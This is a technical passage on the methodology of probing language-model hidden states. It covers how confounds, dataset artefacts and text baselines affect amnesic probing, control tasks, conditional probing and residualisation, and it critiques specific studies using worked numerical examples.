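The removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts from an ordinary linear probe. For a probe with a single direction $w$, it replaces each hidden state $h$ by

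$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The new state has no component along $w$, so that probe can no longer distinguish anything. Another probe may still succeed using a different direction, so the method trains a new one on the modified states, removes its direction too, and repeats. If the property has more than two values, each round removes several directions. The method stops when a new probe's accuracy is less than about one percentage point above that of always guessing the most common label.

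Elazar and colleagues then passed the modified states to BERT's word-prediction layer. Since any change to the states could hurt predictions, they also removed an equal number of random directions and compared the damage. If random removal does as much harm, there is no evidence that the model uses the property. They also gave the model the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained its last layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the label information is enough to explain the damage.

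Coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) passed both controls. Removing this property lowered BERT's word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random removal lowered it only to 89.7%. Accuracy recovered fully when the labels were supplied. It fell most on function words. In one set of examples, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "say" instead of "of" after the removal.

By contrast, a probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, yet removing this information left word accuracy at 94.2%. We would expect this pattern if the transformer encoded phrase beginnings incidentally. But Elazar and colleagues removed the information at the last layer, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal hurt performance, although six properties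 are far too few to rule out a correlation.

Removing a property from an earlier layer is also difficult because INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can recover some of the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. An intervention that leaves predictions intact may therefore have failed to remove the property.

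The random control matters a lot because INLP can remove a large part of the hidden state. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, it removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional states. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and also tried methods that remove less. One of these, mean projection, takes the average hidden state for each label, subtracts the average for all the other labels, and removes the resulting direction. It removes only one direction per label, or 41 for grammatical relations.

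The table gives BERT's word accuracy after removal of each property, followed by its accuracy after removal of the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | INLP, Elazar and colleagues | INLP, repeated | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 7.1% / 12.3% | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% |
| Fine parts of speech | 12.3% / 56.5% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 61.9% / 89.7% | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% |

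In the repetition, INLP failed the control for two of the three properties, because random removal did more damage than targeted removal. With mean projection, targeted removal did more damage in every case, and random removal had little effect. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results. So BERT seems to use information associated with all three properties, but far less than the original figures suggested. For example, removing grammatical relations caused a drop of 87 points with INLP and 15 with mean projection.

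### When the removed direction is an artefact

Better removal methods do not solve confounding, because they remove whatever distinguishes the labels in the probing dataset, and that may be an artefact. The two-coordinate example, with truth in $h_1$ and the source in $h_2$, shows that this can be badly misleading.

Suppose that truth and source agree on every statement, and that the model ignores truth completely. It uses only the sign of $h_2$, to decide whether to continue a text in encyclopedia style or quiz style, and it is right 99.9% of the time. The researcher wants to know whether the model uses truth. The average states are still (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so mean projection removes the direction (1, 3). The second coordinate becomes

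$$h_2' = 0.1\,h_2 - 0.3\,h_1$$

This averages $0.1 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0$ for a true statement from the encyclopedia and also 0 for a false one from the quiz site. The model's choice of style drops to chance (50%).

Both controls would support the wrong conclusion that the model uses truth, when it uses only the source. In a realistic hidden state with thousands of coordinates, removing one random direction would barely affect $h_2$. Giving the model the correct truth labels would restore its performance, because in this dataset they are also perfect labels for the source.

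If each source in the dataset had equal numbers of true and false statements, the two averages would differ only in $h_1$. Mean projection would then remove only $h_1$, and the model's choice of style would not change. The conclusions that the intervention can support therefore depend on the probing dataset, as they do for an ordinary probe.

Kumar and colleagues produced the same kind of error in trained classifiers. They trained a text classifier on examples that all had the same value of some concept, much like a control dataset, so the concept could not help it classify them. They then removed the concept with INLP. This should not have affected performance, but successive rounds eventually destroyed all the features the classifier needed. INLP's probes had also given weight to those features, for the reasons behind the max-margin lemma, so each round removed some of them. Someone using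 amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded from the drop in performance that the classifier used the concept.

Trying to remove a property more thoroughly can make this worse. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives an example in which a word's grammatical number correlates strongly with which word it is. Even after the coordinate for number is perfectly removed, number can still be inferred from the word's identity, so removing all information about it would require erasing the whole state. Experiments in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) show a similar trade-off across several methods. Stronger interventions generally removed more of the target property but also did more damage to other properties.

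Elazar and colleagues warn that their classifiers can rely on any feature that correlates with the label. A successful amnesic experiment is good evidence that the model uses something in the removed directions, but it doesn't show that this is the property the researcher labeled.

### Do probe scores predict what models can do?

If models generally used the syntax that probes find, one might expect models with higher probe scores to make better grammatical judgements. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their probes reconstructed a sentence's grammatical structure (its parse tree) from the hidden states of its words. They tested the models' judgements on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model is right if it gives the grammatical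 sentence the higher probability.

None of the three types of probe significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP. For the standard probe, the regression explained about 5% of the differences between models, after adjustment for sample size (p = 0.117). The relationship was significant for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to.

Agarwal and colleagues were cautious about that exception because of a control probe. A generally better model could score higher on both syntax probes and BLiMP, so they trained another probe to predict something unrelated to sentence structure, the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. This probe's score significantly predicted how well models handle irregular word forms. A single probe's score can therefore correlate with one set of judgements even if the probe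 recovers no syntactic information.

They also tested, within each model, whether the probe found the crucial connection between words when the model chose the correct sentence and missed it when the model chose wrongly. To choose between "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is", for instance, a model should benefit from connecting "keys" with the verb. On three of four difficult sets of sentence pairs, the probe's success matched the model's only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

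The comparison between models is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that probing does "not at all" predict performance. With 32 models, the overall result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The models also differ in architecture, size and training data, and any of these differences could hide a relationship or create one. The mismatches within models avoid this problem because each comparison holds the model and its training data fixed.

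## What can be predicted from the text alone

Many artefacts are visible in the text. A researcher can check for them before training a probe by measuring how well she can predict the task label without the model's learned states. If word counts alone distinguish true statements from false ones with 96% accuracy, a probe with 97% accuracy improves on that by only one percentage point.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) makes this comparison throughout. When a small model doesn't know an answer, it may refuse or make something up, and Kazei tested whether the hidden state at the end of the question already predicts which it will do. The dataset has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, many of them about events after the model's training cutoff. The table gives cross-validated accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model. The margin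 is the probe's accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline. Some baselines also use the question's subject and expected difficulty.

| What the probe predicts | Most common label | Counted features | Word n-grams | Strongest baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer or not | 70.0% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Event before or after the cutoff | 62.2% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 |
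| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Correct answer or not, obscure questions only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 75.2% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

### Baselines without learned hidden states

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. Qwen answered 30% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "incorrect" gives 70% accuracy. This baseline corrects for unequal class sizes, but it does not use the text, so it cannot reveal any artefacts there.

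Counted features include length, the number of capitalised words and whether the question mentions a year. They predict whether an event came before or after the cutoff with 95.2% accuracy, mostly because the year reveals the answer. On this label, the probe beats always guessing the most common answer by 36 points, but it beats the counted features by only 3. However, this baseline can expose only the artefacts that someone thought to count.

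Word n-grams are single words and short sequences of words. A common method, TF-IDF, gives each n-gram a weight that rises with its frequency in the text and falls with the number of other texts that contain it. A logistic regression on these weights can find differences in vocabulary, topic or template that nobody listed in advance. Wang and colleagues found that n-gram classifiers detected harmful requests about as well as probes did.

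N-grams can also explain much of a probe's success on a more technical label. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) trained probes on 22 models to predict how strong the evidence for a medical claim was, on a four-level scale. The median AUROC was 0.718. After comparing the probes with a TF-IDF classifier, Tayebi Arasteh concluded that the signal was largely lexical. Among six models of the same family, AUROC was highest in the smallest (0.757, with 0.6 billion parameters) and lowest in the one with 14 billion (0.704). This fits the conclusion, because probes that depended on medical understanding would be unlikely to do best on the smallest model.

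N-grams miss meanings that depend on how words combine. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 for sentiment, against 0.97 for a method that uses hidden states. According to the paper, the difference comes from sarcasm and phrases like "not bad". An n-gram classifier also needs plenty of labelled text. The paper's TF-IDF baseline for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000. A researcher who trains the baseline on too little data will therefore overestimate what the hidden states add.

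The choice of test data matters too. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a TF-IDF classifier on synthetic data and found that it did significantly worse than a probe on other datasets. This is good evidence that the probe had learned more than a word list. But it doesn't rule out an artefact such as formal tone, which the probe could recognise in unfamiliar words but the TF-IDF classifier could not.

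Another baseline keeps the model's architecture but replaces its learned weights with random ones. The hidden states still depend on the text, so a probe can use them to identify words and perhaps estimate length. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model made of recurrent networks, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors. Most of the score therefore required no learning about how words behave in context.

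A random model is a less useful baseline when training makes an artefact easier to read. A model trained on a lot of encyclopedia prose may represent its style clearly, while a random model does not. A probe could then beat the random baseline by a wide margin and still be detecting the text's source.

A fixed text embedding, such as the average of a text's GloVe vectors, fills part of this gap. It places "doctor" near "physician", so it can expose an artefact spread over many related words, but averaging discards word order and most differences in layout. An embedding from a full sentence encoder keeps more, but it may represent truth as well as style. If a classifier trained on it performs as well as the probe, the researcher still doesn't know whether the two classifiers are using truth or style.

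A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't add information about the input, only make it easier to use. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares this with decryption, since an encrypted document contains the same information as the original but is much less useful to a reader. A text baseline is therefore useful only if it is too simple to determine the property itself.

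A simple baseline can do well for legitimate reasons, because some properties show in the choice of words. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) describes probes that identify operations in a model's written reasoning. Overall, the probes beat n-gram classifiers in each of three models, but the n-grams were slightly ahead on decomposition (breaking a problem into parts) because models use stock phrases when they do it. A probe that detects those phrases reveals little about the reasoning, even though the phrases are not an artifact of how the dataset was assembled.

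### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task from its training labels. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe that can identify each word from the hidden state can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, even if the hidden state does not represent nouns.

To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in the real task, drawn so that each tag was about as frequent as before. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the training and test data was an adverb. The hidden states cannot represent this arbitrary mapping, so a probe can only learn it by identifying words and memorising their tags. They define

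$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units left its accuracy on real tags almost unchanged and made it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

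Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first but more selective, with a selectivity of 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo learned about parts of speech.

Sahoo and colleagues shuffled the labels, which gives each example its own random label, so nothing a probe learns in training helps on the test set. A control task instead gives a word the same random tag throughout, so a probe that has memorised the tag in training will also get that word right in the test.

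Like shuffling, a control task cannot detect an artefact that predicts the label. In the two-coordinate example, where truth and source always agree, the probe is 99.9% accurate on held-out statements. If the researcher builds a control task by giving each subject ("Paris", "oxygen") a random label, the probe's control accuracy is 50%, because the two coordinates contain nothing about the subject. Its selectivity is therefore 49.9, almost the highest possible. Yet its accuracy is close to chance once each source contains equal numbers of true and false statements. A simple probe can have high selectivity while relying on a strong artefact, because using the artefact requires no memorisation.

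This limits what control tasks can verify in large collections of datasets. *Holmes*, a benchmark of 208 probing datasets by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, uses control tasks to check its probes. These guard against memorisation but do not show whether any of the datasets has an artefact. Of the 274 probing studies that Waldis and colleagues reviewed, only 12.5% were mainly about methodology.

### When neighbouring words are enough

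Many probing studies give the probe one word's hidden state at a time, assuming this prevents it from working out the answer from the rest of the sentence. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how much of the sentence that hidden state reveals by training small neural networks to identify nearby words from the BERT hidden state of one word, choosing from a vocabulary of 8,282.

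A probe could recover the next word 62.3% of the time from layer 3 of BERT, and the previous word 51.2% of the time from layer 2. The best accuracy was 24.2% for words two steps away and 14.7% for words three steps away. In the layer before BERT mixes in any context, accuracy was between 6% and 12%. These figures probably understate the problem, because a probe that mistakes "walked" for "walks" may still have enough information for many tasks.

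Kunz and Kuhlmann propose a context-only hypothesis, that the probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words. A probe for parts of speech could learn that a word after "the" is often a noun, even if the hidden state doesn't represent grammar. They argue that researchers who claim to find linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines don't allow them to. Control tasks and random word vectors test only memorisation, and ordinary word embeddings contain no information about a word's neighbours in a given sentence. An untrained network does mix in neighbouring words, but a trained one may outperform it only because it preserves their identities better.

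The same reasoning applies to probes on whole texts. But Kunz and Kuhlmann show only that context could explain a probing score, not that it explains any particular one.

### Does the probe use the cue?

If a probe and an n-gram text baseline both reach 97% accuracy, they may still be using different features. The baseline shows that an artefact in the text is sufficient to reach that accuracy, but it doesn't show that the probe relies on it.

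One reply is that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that the model represents the property. If a word list does equally well, the score alone does not support the claim, even if the claim is true. A researcher can also test the objection by checking the probe's accuracy on examples where the artefact gives the wrong answer or none. Accuracy should fall on these examples if the probe relies on the artefact.

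Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) ran such a test on 17 datasets in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. In edge probing, the probe receives only the hidden states of one or two words or phrases and predicts a grammatical or semantic label, such as "person" for "Barack Obama". Critics had noted that encoders with random weights often scored about as well as pretrained ones on these tests.

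Ray Choudhury and Kalra suspected that many test items were repeats from the training data, and they defined three heuristics that need no hidden states:

- Mem-Exact applies when a test item occurs in training with only one label, and predicts that label.
- Mem-Freq uses how often each label occurred with the item in training.
- Mem-Uniform, a control, picks a label at random, with all labels equally likely.

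Mem-Exact solved 97.1% of the part-of-speech items from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of parsed English, but only 3.4% of items in a dataset about relations between nouns. For each heuristic, Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the test items it could solve and tested the same probes on the rest. The table shows the effect of removing the Mem-Exact items for probes with one hidden layer on BERT. The accuracies on the full test sets are calculated from the filtered accuracies and the percentage drops in the paper.

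| Task | Full test: pretrained / random | Filtered test: pretrained / random |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1% / 82.9% | 84.3% / 48.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on (CoNLL-2003) | 96.9% / 85.0% | 86.6% / 57.3% |
| Whether two words are grammatically linked (Penn Treebank) | 90.1% / 82.2% | 86.7% / 80.1% |

For parts of speech, the gap between the pretrained and random encoders grew from 14 points to 35. Random encoders lost a larger share of their accuracy in 11 of the 17 datasets, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that memorisable test items had largely hidden the advantage of pretraining. For grammatical links, however, the gap shrank slightly, so memorising repeated items can't explain why the random encoder does well there.

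Probes on pretrained encoders also lost accuracy, perhaps because they had memorised some labels or because the remaining items are harder. The filter kept only new or ambiguous items, about 1,600 of the Penn Treebank's 56,684 part-of-speech test items. Comparing pretrained and random encoders is more informative than looking at either drop alone because both are tested on the same hard items.

Filtering can also change the class balance. On a dataset about whether two phrases refer to the same thing, linear probes became more accurate after filtering. Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute this to class imbalance, since 78% of the original test items were labeled "no". After they balanced the classes, accuracy fell as expected.

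### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can obscure what the hidden states contribute. Suppose a word's identity determines its part of speech for 90% of words, and the hidden state represents the part of speech only for the other 10%, which are ambiguous. A baseline that uses word identity and gets half of the ambiguous words right has 95% accuracy. A probe on the hidden state gets all the ambiguous words right, and if it guesses a fifth of the others correctly, its accuracy is 28%. The difference is −67 points, even though the hidden state provides the information needed to resolve the ambiguous words and word identity does not.

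Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the baseline's information to both probes. Let $B$ be the baseline representation, $\phi(X)$ the hidden state computed from the text $X$, and $\mathrm{Perf}$ the performance of a trained probe. Conditional probing measures

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The brackets mean that the vectors are joined end to end, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros that replaces the hidden state. In the example, a probe with both kinds of information could reach 100%, so the result would be +5 points.

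Hewitt and colleagues usually measure a probe's performance as the number of bits by which it reduces uncertainty about the label. In ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditioning on word embeddings gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent difference between the layers came from information already in the embeddings. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that was missing from the embeddings persisted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

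For a dataset confound, $B$ can be a list of artefacts or the output of an n-gram classifier. Tayebi Arasteh used the second, adding a TF-IDF classifier's score to the hidden states. He also compared pairs of claims with nearly identical wording but different evidence grades, on which a word-count classifier can do no better than chance.

The two-coordinate example shows how much the result depends on the dataset. If $B$ is the source, recorded without error, the hidden state adds only its truth coordinate, which is 84.1% accurate on its own.

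| How often source and truth agree | Source alone | Source and hidden state | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 95% of examples | 95.0% | 96.0% | 1.0 point |
| 50% of examples | 50.0% | 84.1% | 34.1 points |

The hidden state represents truth equally well in all three rows, so a gain of zero doesn't show that truth is missing from it. When a source always agrees with the label, adding the hidden state can't improve the prediction.

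A positive gain can also mislead if $B$ measures the artefact badly. Suppose source and truth always agree, but $B$ identifies the source correctly only 90% of the time. Adding the source coordinate $h_2$ alone would raise accuracy by almost 10 points, even though it carries no information about truth beyond its agreement with the source. Conditional probing shows that hidden states add something to a particular baseline, so conditioning on length does not rule out vocabulary as the explanation.

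### Keeping near-duplicates together

All these comparisons assume that the test examples are really new. Researchers often generate many examples from one template, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?", and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

Suppose a dataset has 20 templates with 40 questions each. A model refuses 90% of the questions from half of the templates and 10% of those from the other half. A probe that only recognises templates can learn which ones the model usually refuses and get 90% accuracy on a random split. If the researcher holds out whole templates instead, the probe is tested on templates it wasn't trained on, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

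In a grouped split, the researcher groups examples by a shared feature, such as their template or source passage, and puts each whole group in either the training set or the test set. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* splits its data by question, for both the probes and the n-gram classifiers, so pieces of reasoning about one question never appear in both sets.

Kazei reports that it did not group the folds. The questions came from 21 templated source files with up to 100 items each, and an automated audit of the 400 unverified questions found 63 groups of near-duplicates. Of those 400 questions, 330 came from four files written to elicit refusals. A probe that recognised these files could therefore have an advantage in predicting refusals.

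Kazei argues that such leakage helps the text baselines at least as much as the probe. That is plausible, since n-grams capture templates easily, but only a grouped split could confirm it. The hidden states might reveal near-duplicates that n-grams miss, in which case part of the 7.4-point margin for refusals could come from leakage. The smaller margins are doubtful even without leakage, because Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines. This produces a slightly positive margin on average even when the hidden states add nothing.

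An intervention separately supports the refusal result. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and added the refusal probe's direction to the hidden state. When the added vector was slightly smaller than the hidden state, the share of answers that opened with a typical refusal phrase rose from 10% to 97%, although only 30% became complete refusals. Random vectors smaller than the hidden state had no such effect. A direction that only identified templates would be unlikely to do this, so the probe probably found something connected with how Qwen begins a refusal.

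Grouping works only when each label occurs in several groups. A researcher with one encyclopedia and one quiz site cannot hold out either source, because each is the only source of its label.

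## When each class comes from its own dataset

Researchers who compare types of reasoning usually take each type from its own benchmark, so they have the same problem as the researcher with one encyclopedia and one quiz site. To show how misleading this design can be, Sahoo and colleagues reproduced it and got perfect probe accuracy. When they then tried to remove the benchmark's influence from the hidden states, accuracy fell to chance. They concluded that the model had no separate representations of the types of reasoning, only of the formats.

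They are right that the perfect accuracy is not evidence that the model represents types of reasoning. But the drop to chance isn't evidence that it lacks these representations, because the same analysis would have reduced accuracy to chance even in a model that represented types of reasoning perfectly.

### One benchmark per type of reasoning

The study covers deduction (drawing a conclusion that must follow from the premises), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation for some observations). The dataset has 750 multiple-choice questions, 250 for each type of reasoning.

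| Type | Benchmark | Task | Options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI | Choose the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues gave all the questions to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. They used one prompt template and switched off the model's "thinking" mode, which could have added stylistic differences. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe to predict the type of reasoning from the hidden state taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. Cross-validated accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32.

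Every LogiQA question is labeled deductive and every ARC question inductive, without anyone judging what kind of reasoning each question needs. The task label therefore only records which dataset a question came from.

Sahoo and colleagues admit that some ARC questions may involve other types of reasoning, and they argue that this strengthens their case. If a probe detected the reasoning a question requires, its output would differ from the benchmark's label on those questions, so it could not score 100%. This is a good argument about what the probe detects, but its strength depends on how many questions are mislabelled, which nobody counted. It doesn't show whether the hidden states also encode the type of reasoning, because an artefact that perfectly separates the classes is enough for a probe to score 100%.

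A study can also label examples by prompt instead of by benchmark. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate instruction prompt for each type of reasoning, such as one that tells the model to infer a general rule from several facts. If the prompt serves as the label, a probe can separate the classes by the prompts' wording rather than by the type of reasoning.

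### Comparing the label with the source

Sahoo and colleagues first ran a source-prediction test, in which they trained an identical probe to predict which benchmark a question came from. It also had 100% accuracy. They recommend that researchers always report this figure next to the accuracy for the task label, but here the two figures had to be equal because the two sets of labels are identical.

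The test is more informative when source and label can differ. In the two-coordinate example, suppose that truth and source agree in 95% of statements. A linear probe can then identify the source with 99.9% accuracy and truth with 95.2%. This shows that a strong artefact is available, but not that the truth probe uses it, because the source would be just as easy to identify in a dataset where it was unrelated to truth.

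The second check used only the number of answer options. Sahoo and colleagues report that a logistic regression on this number had 33.3% accuracy, which cannot be right for these classes. All 250 questions with two options are abductive, so a classifier can label every one of them correctly. The other 500 have four options, half of them deductive and half inductive, so calling them all deductive gets 250 right. The total is

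$$\frac{250 + 250}{750} = 66.7\%$$

The reported figure may count only the abductive questions, which make up 33.3% of the dataset. A classifier that uses only the number of options gets halfway from chance to a perfect score. But the reported figure equals chance accuracy for three classes, so a reader could conclude that the number of options is uninformative. Correcting the figure strengthens the paper's argument that format is a serious confound.

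In the third check, Sahoo and colleagues kept only the 500 questions with four options. The probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so it doesn't need the number of options to tell them apart. They attribute the remaining separation to vocabulary, syntax and subject matter. That is likely, given how different a logic passage is from a science question, but a model that represented deduction and induction separately would give the same result.

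### Residualisation

The main evidence for the paper's conclusion comes from residualisation, which subtracts from the hidden states whatever a regression can predict from a list of artefacts. It has four steps:

1. Describe each text by its artefacts. Sahoo and colleagues used the source, the number of options and the length of the model's response.
2. For each coordinate of the hidden state, fit a regression that predicts its value from the artefacts. With 5,120 coordinates, this means 5,120 regressions.
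3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value. What remains is the residual.
4. Train a new probe on the residuals.

If residual accuracy stays high, linear effects of the listed artefacts cannot fully explain the original score. In this study, accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5% for both reasoning type and source. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no reasoning-specific geometry remains.

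When the source is on the list and no other artefacts vary, ordinary least squares predicts the average hidden state of each source for every text from that source. Residualisation therefore subtracts the average LogiQA state from every LogiQA question, and does the same for ARC and αNLI, so each benchmark's average becomes zero. Since all the deductive questions come from LogiQA, the deductive average is also zero, as are the averages of the other two classes.

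If a model had one coordinate that encoded the type of reasoning perfectly, with 1 for deductive, 2 for inductive and 3 for abductive, the average on that coordinate would be 1 for LogiQA, 2 for ARC and 3 for αNLI. Subtracting each dataset's average from its own questions would leave 0 for every question. This would erase even a perfect encoding of reasoning type, and a probe on that coordinate would score 33.3%.

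A linear probe can't find anything else in the residuals to compensate. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the erasure method of that name, proves that if all classes have the same average, no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than one that ignores its input. The proof is short. For a convex loss $L$, such as the one that logistic regression minimises, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + w \cdot h,\, z) \mid z\big] \;\ge\; L\big(b + w \cdot \mathbb{E}[h \mid z],\, z\big)$$

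The average loss on a class is at least the loss at the class average. If every class has the same average, this lower bound is the loss of a constant prediction. Training therefore can't do better than setting all the weights to zero, which makes the probe give every question the same answer.

Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of least squares that slightly shrinks the coefficients, so traces of the differences between benchmarks may have remained. Apart from those traces, the design alone would have produced the fall to chance with any model.

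Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the step may remove genuine signal along with the format. They suggest leaving the source off the list and removing only the number of options and the response length. This would be less drastic but probably no more conclusive, because the probe separated LogiQA from ARC even with the number of options held constant. The probe would likely keep much of its accuracy, which could still come from either vocabulary or reasoning. Removing response length is also questionable, because different types of reasoning may naturally take different amounts of writing.

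### Evidence from the model's behaviour

Two further experiments do not depend on residualisation. In the first, Sahoo and colleagues wrote a short description of each type of reasoning and assigned each of the model's written answers to the most similar description, using the model's hidden states to measure similarity. The assigned type matched the benchmark's type 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They take this low agreement to mean that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks.

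But they had said that agreement significantly above chance would show the model adapting its strategy. With 750 answers, the standard error at chance is about 1.7 percentage points, so 42.5% is roughly five standard errors above chance. By that criterion, the model does adapt somewhat. The benchmark could again explain the result, since answers to logic questions probably mention rules and premises whatever reasoning produced them.

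The second experiment was a steering test. Sahoo and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states of two types of reasoning, scaled it and added it to the hidden states at layer 32 while the model answered questions that it had previously got wrong. After steering, it answered 40.0% of them correctly. Random directions of the same size gave 31.7% on average, and five of the 20 random directions apparently did at least as well as the targeted one. The p-value is therefore

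$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{20 + 1} = 0.286$$

This test was too small to support the paper's claim that it confirms the geometry has no functional role. It used at most 15 questions. If it used all 15, the targeted direction rescued six and the average random direction almost five. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result could have been significant only if the targeted direction had beaten all 20.

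A larger test would still have the confound. The difference between the deductive and inductive averages is also the difference between LogiQA and ARC, so the steering direction may mostly reflect differences in format. If steering along it has no effect, a separate direction for reasoning might still have one, and if steering does have an effect, the format could be the cause.

### When source and label sometimes differ

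Residualisation can also remove the property when confounding is only partial. In the two-coordinate example, the hidden state has coordinates $h_1 = z + e_1$ and $h_2 = 3s + e_2$, where $z$ is truth and $s$ is the source.

If source and truth always agree, regressing each coordinate on $s$ gives slopes of 1 and 3. The residuals are $h_1 - s = e_1$ and $h_2 - 3s = e_2$, which are pure noise. The new probe's accuracy is 50%, although $h_1$ carried the truth signal before the subtraction.

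If they agree in 95% of statements, the slope for $h_1$ is 0.9, even though the source has no influence on that coordinate. The regression credits the source with everything that varies along with it, and truth does. The residual is

$$h_1 - 0.9s = z - 0.9s + e_1$$

For a true statement from the encyclopedia, the signal shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and accuracy is $\Phi(0.1) = 54.0\%$. For a true statement from the quiz site, the signal grows to 1.9, and accuracy is $\Phi(1.9) = 97.1\%$. Only 5% of statements are exceptions like this second one, so overall accuracy is $0.95 \times 54.0\% + 0.05 \times 97.1\% = 56.1\%$. A probe that used $h_1$ without correction would be 84.1% accurate.

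The researcher can repair the second case by including the label in the regression. For each coordinate $j$, she fits

$$h_j = a_j + b_j z + c_j s + \text{error}$$

and subtracts only the source's part, $c_j s$. The exceptions let the regression distinguish the two influences. It finds $b_1 = 1$ and $c_1 = 0$ for the first coordinate, and $b_2 = 0$ and $c_2 = 3$ for the second. The subtraction leaves $h_1$ intact and reduces $h_2$ to noise, so a probe can reach the full 84.1%. She needs labels only to estimate the coefficients on the training data. On a test statement, she subtracts $c_j s$ without knowing whether the statement is true.

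When source and truth always agree, the columns for $z$ and $s$ are identical, and the data determine only the sum $b_j + c_j$. For $h_1$ the sum is 1. The regression fits equally well with $b_1 = 1$ and $c_1 = 0$, which would preserve the truth signal, and with $b_1 = 0$ and $c_1 = 1$, which would remove it. Software may still print an answer, particularly if the regression has a penalty, but the split between $b_1$ and $c_1$ will then depend on the penalty.

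| Accuracy on held-out data from the same sources | Source and truth always agree | They agree in 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| After regression on source alone | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| After joint regression on source and truth | undefined | 84.1% |
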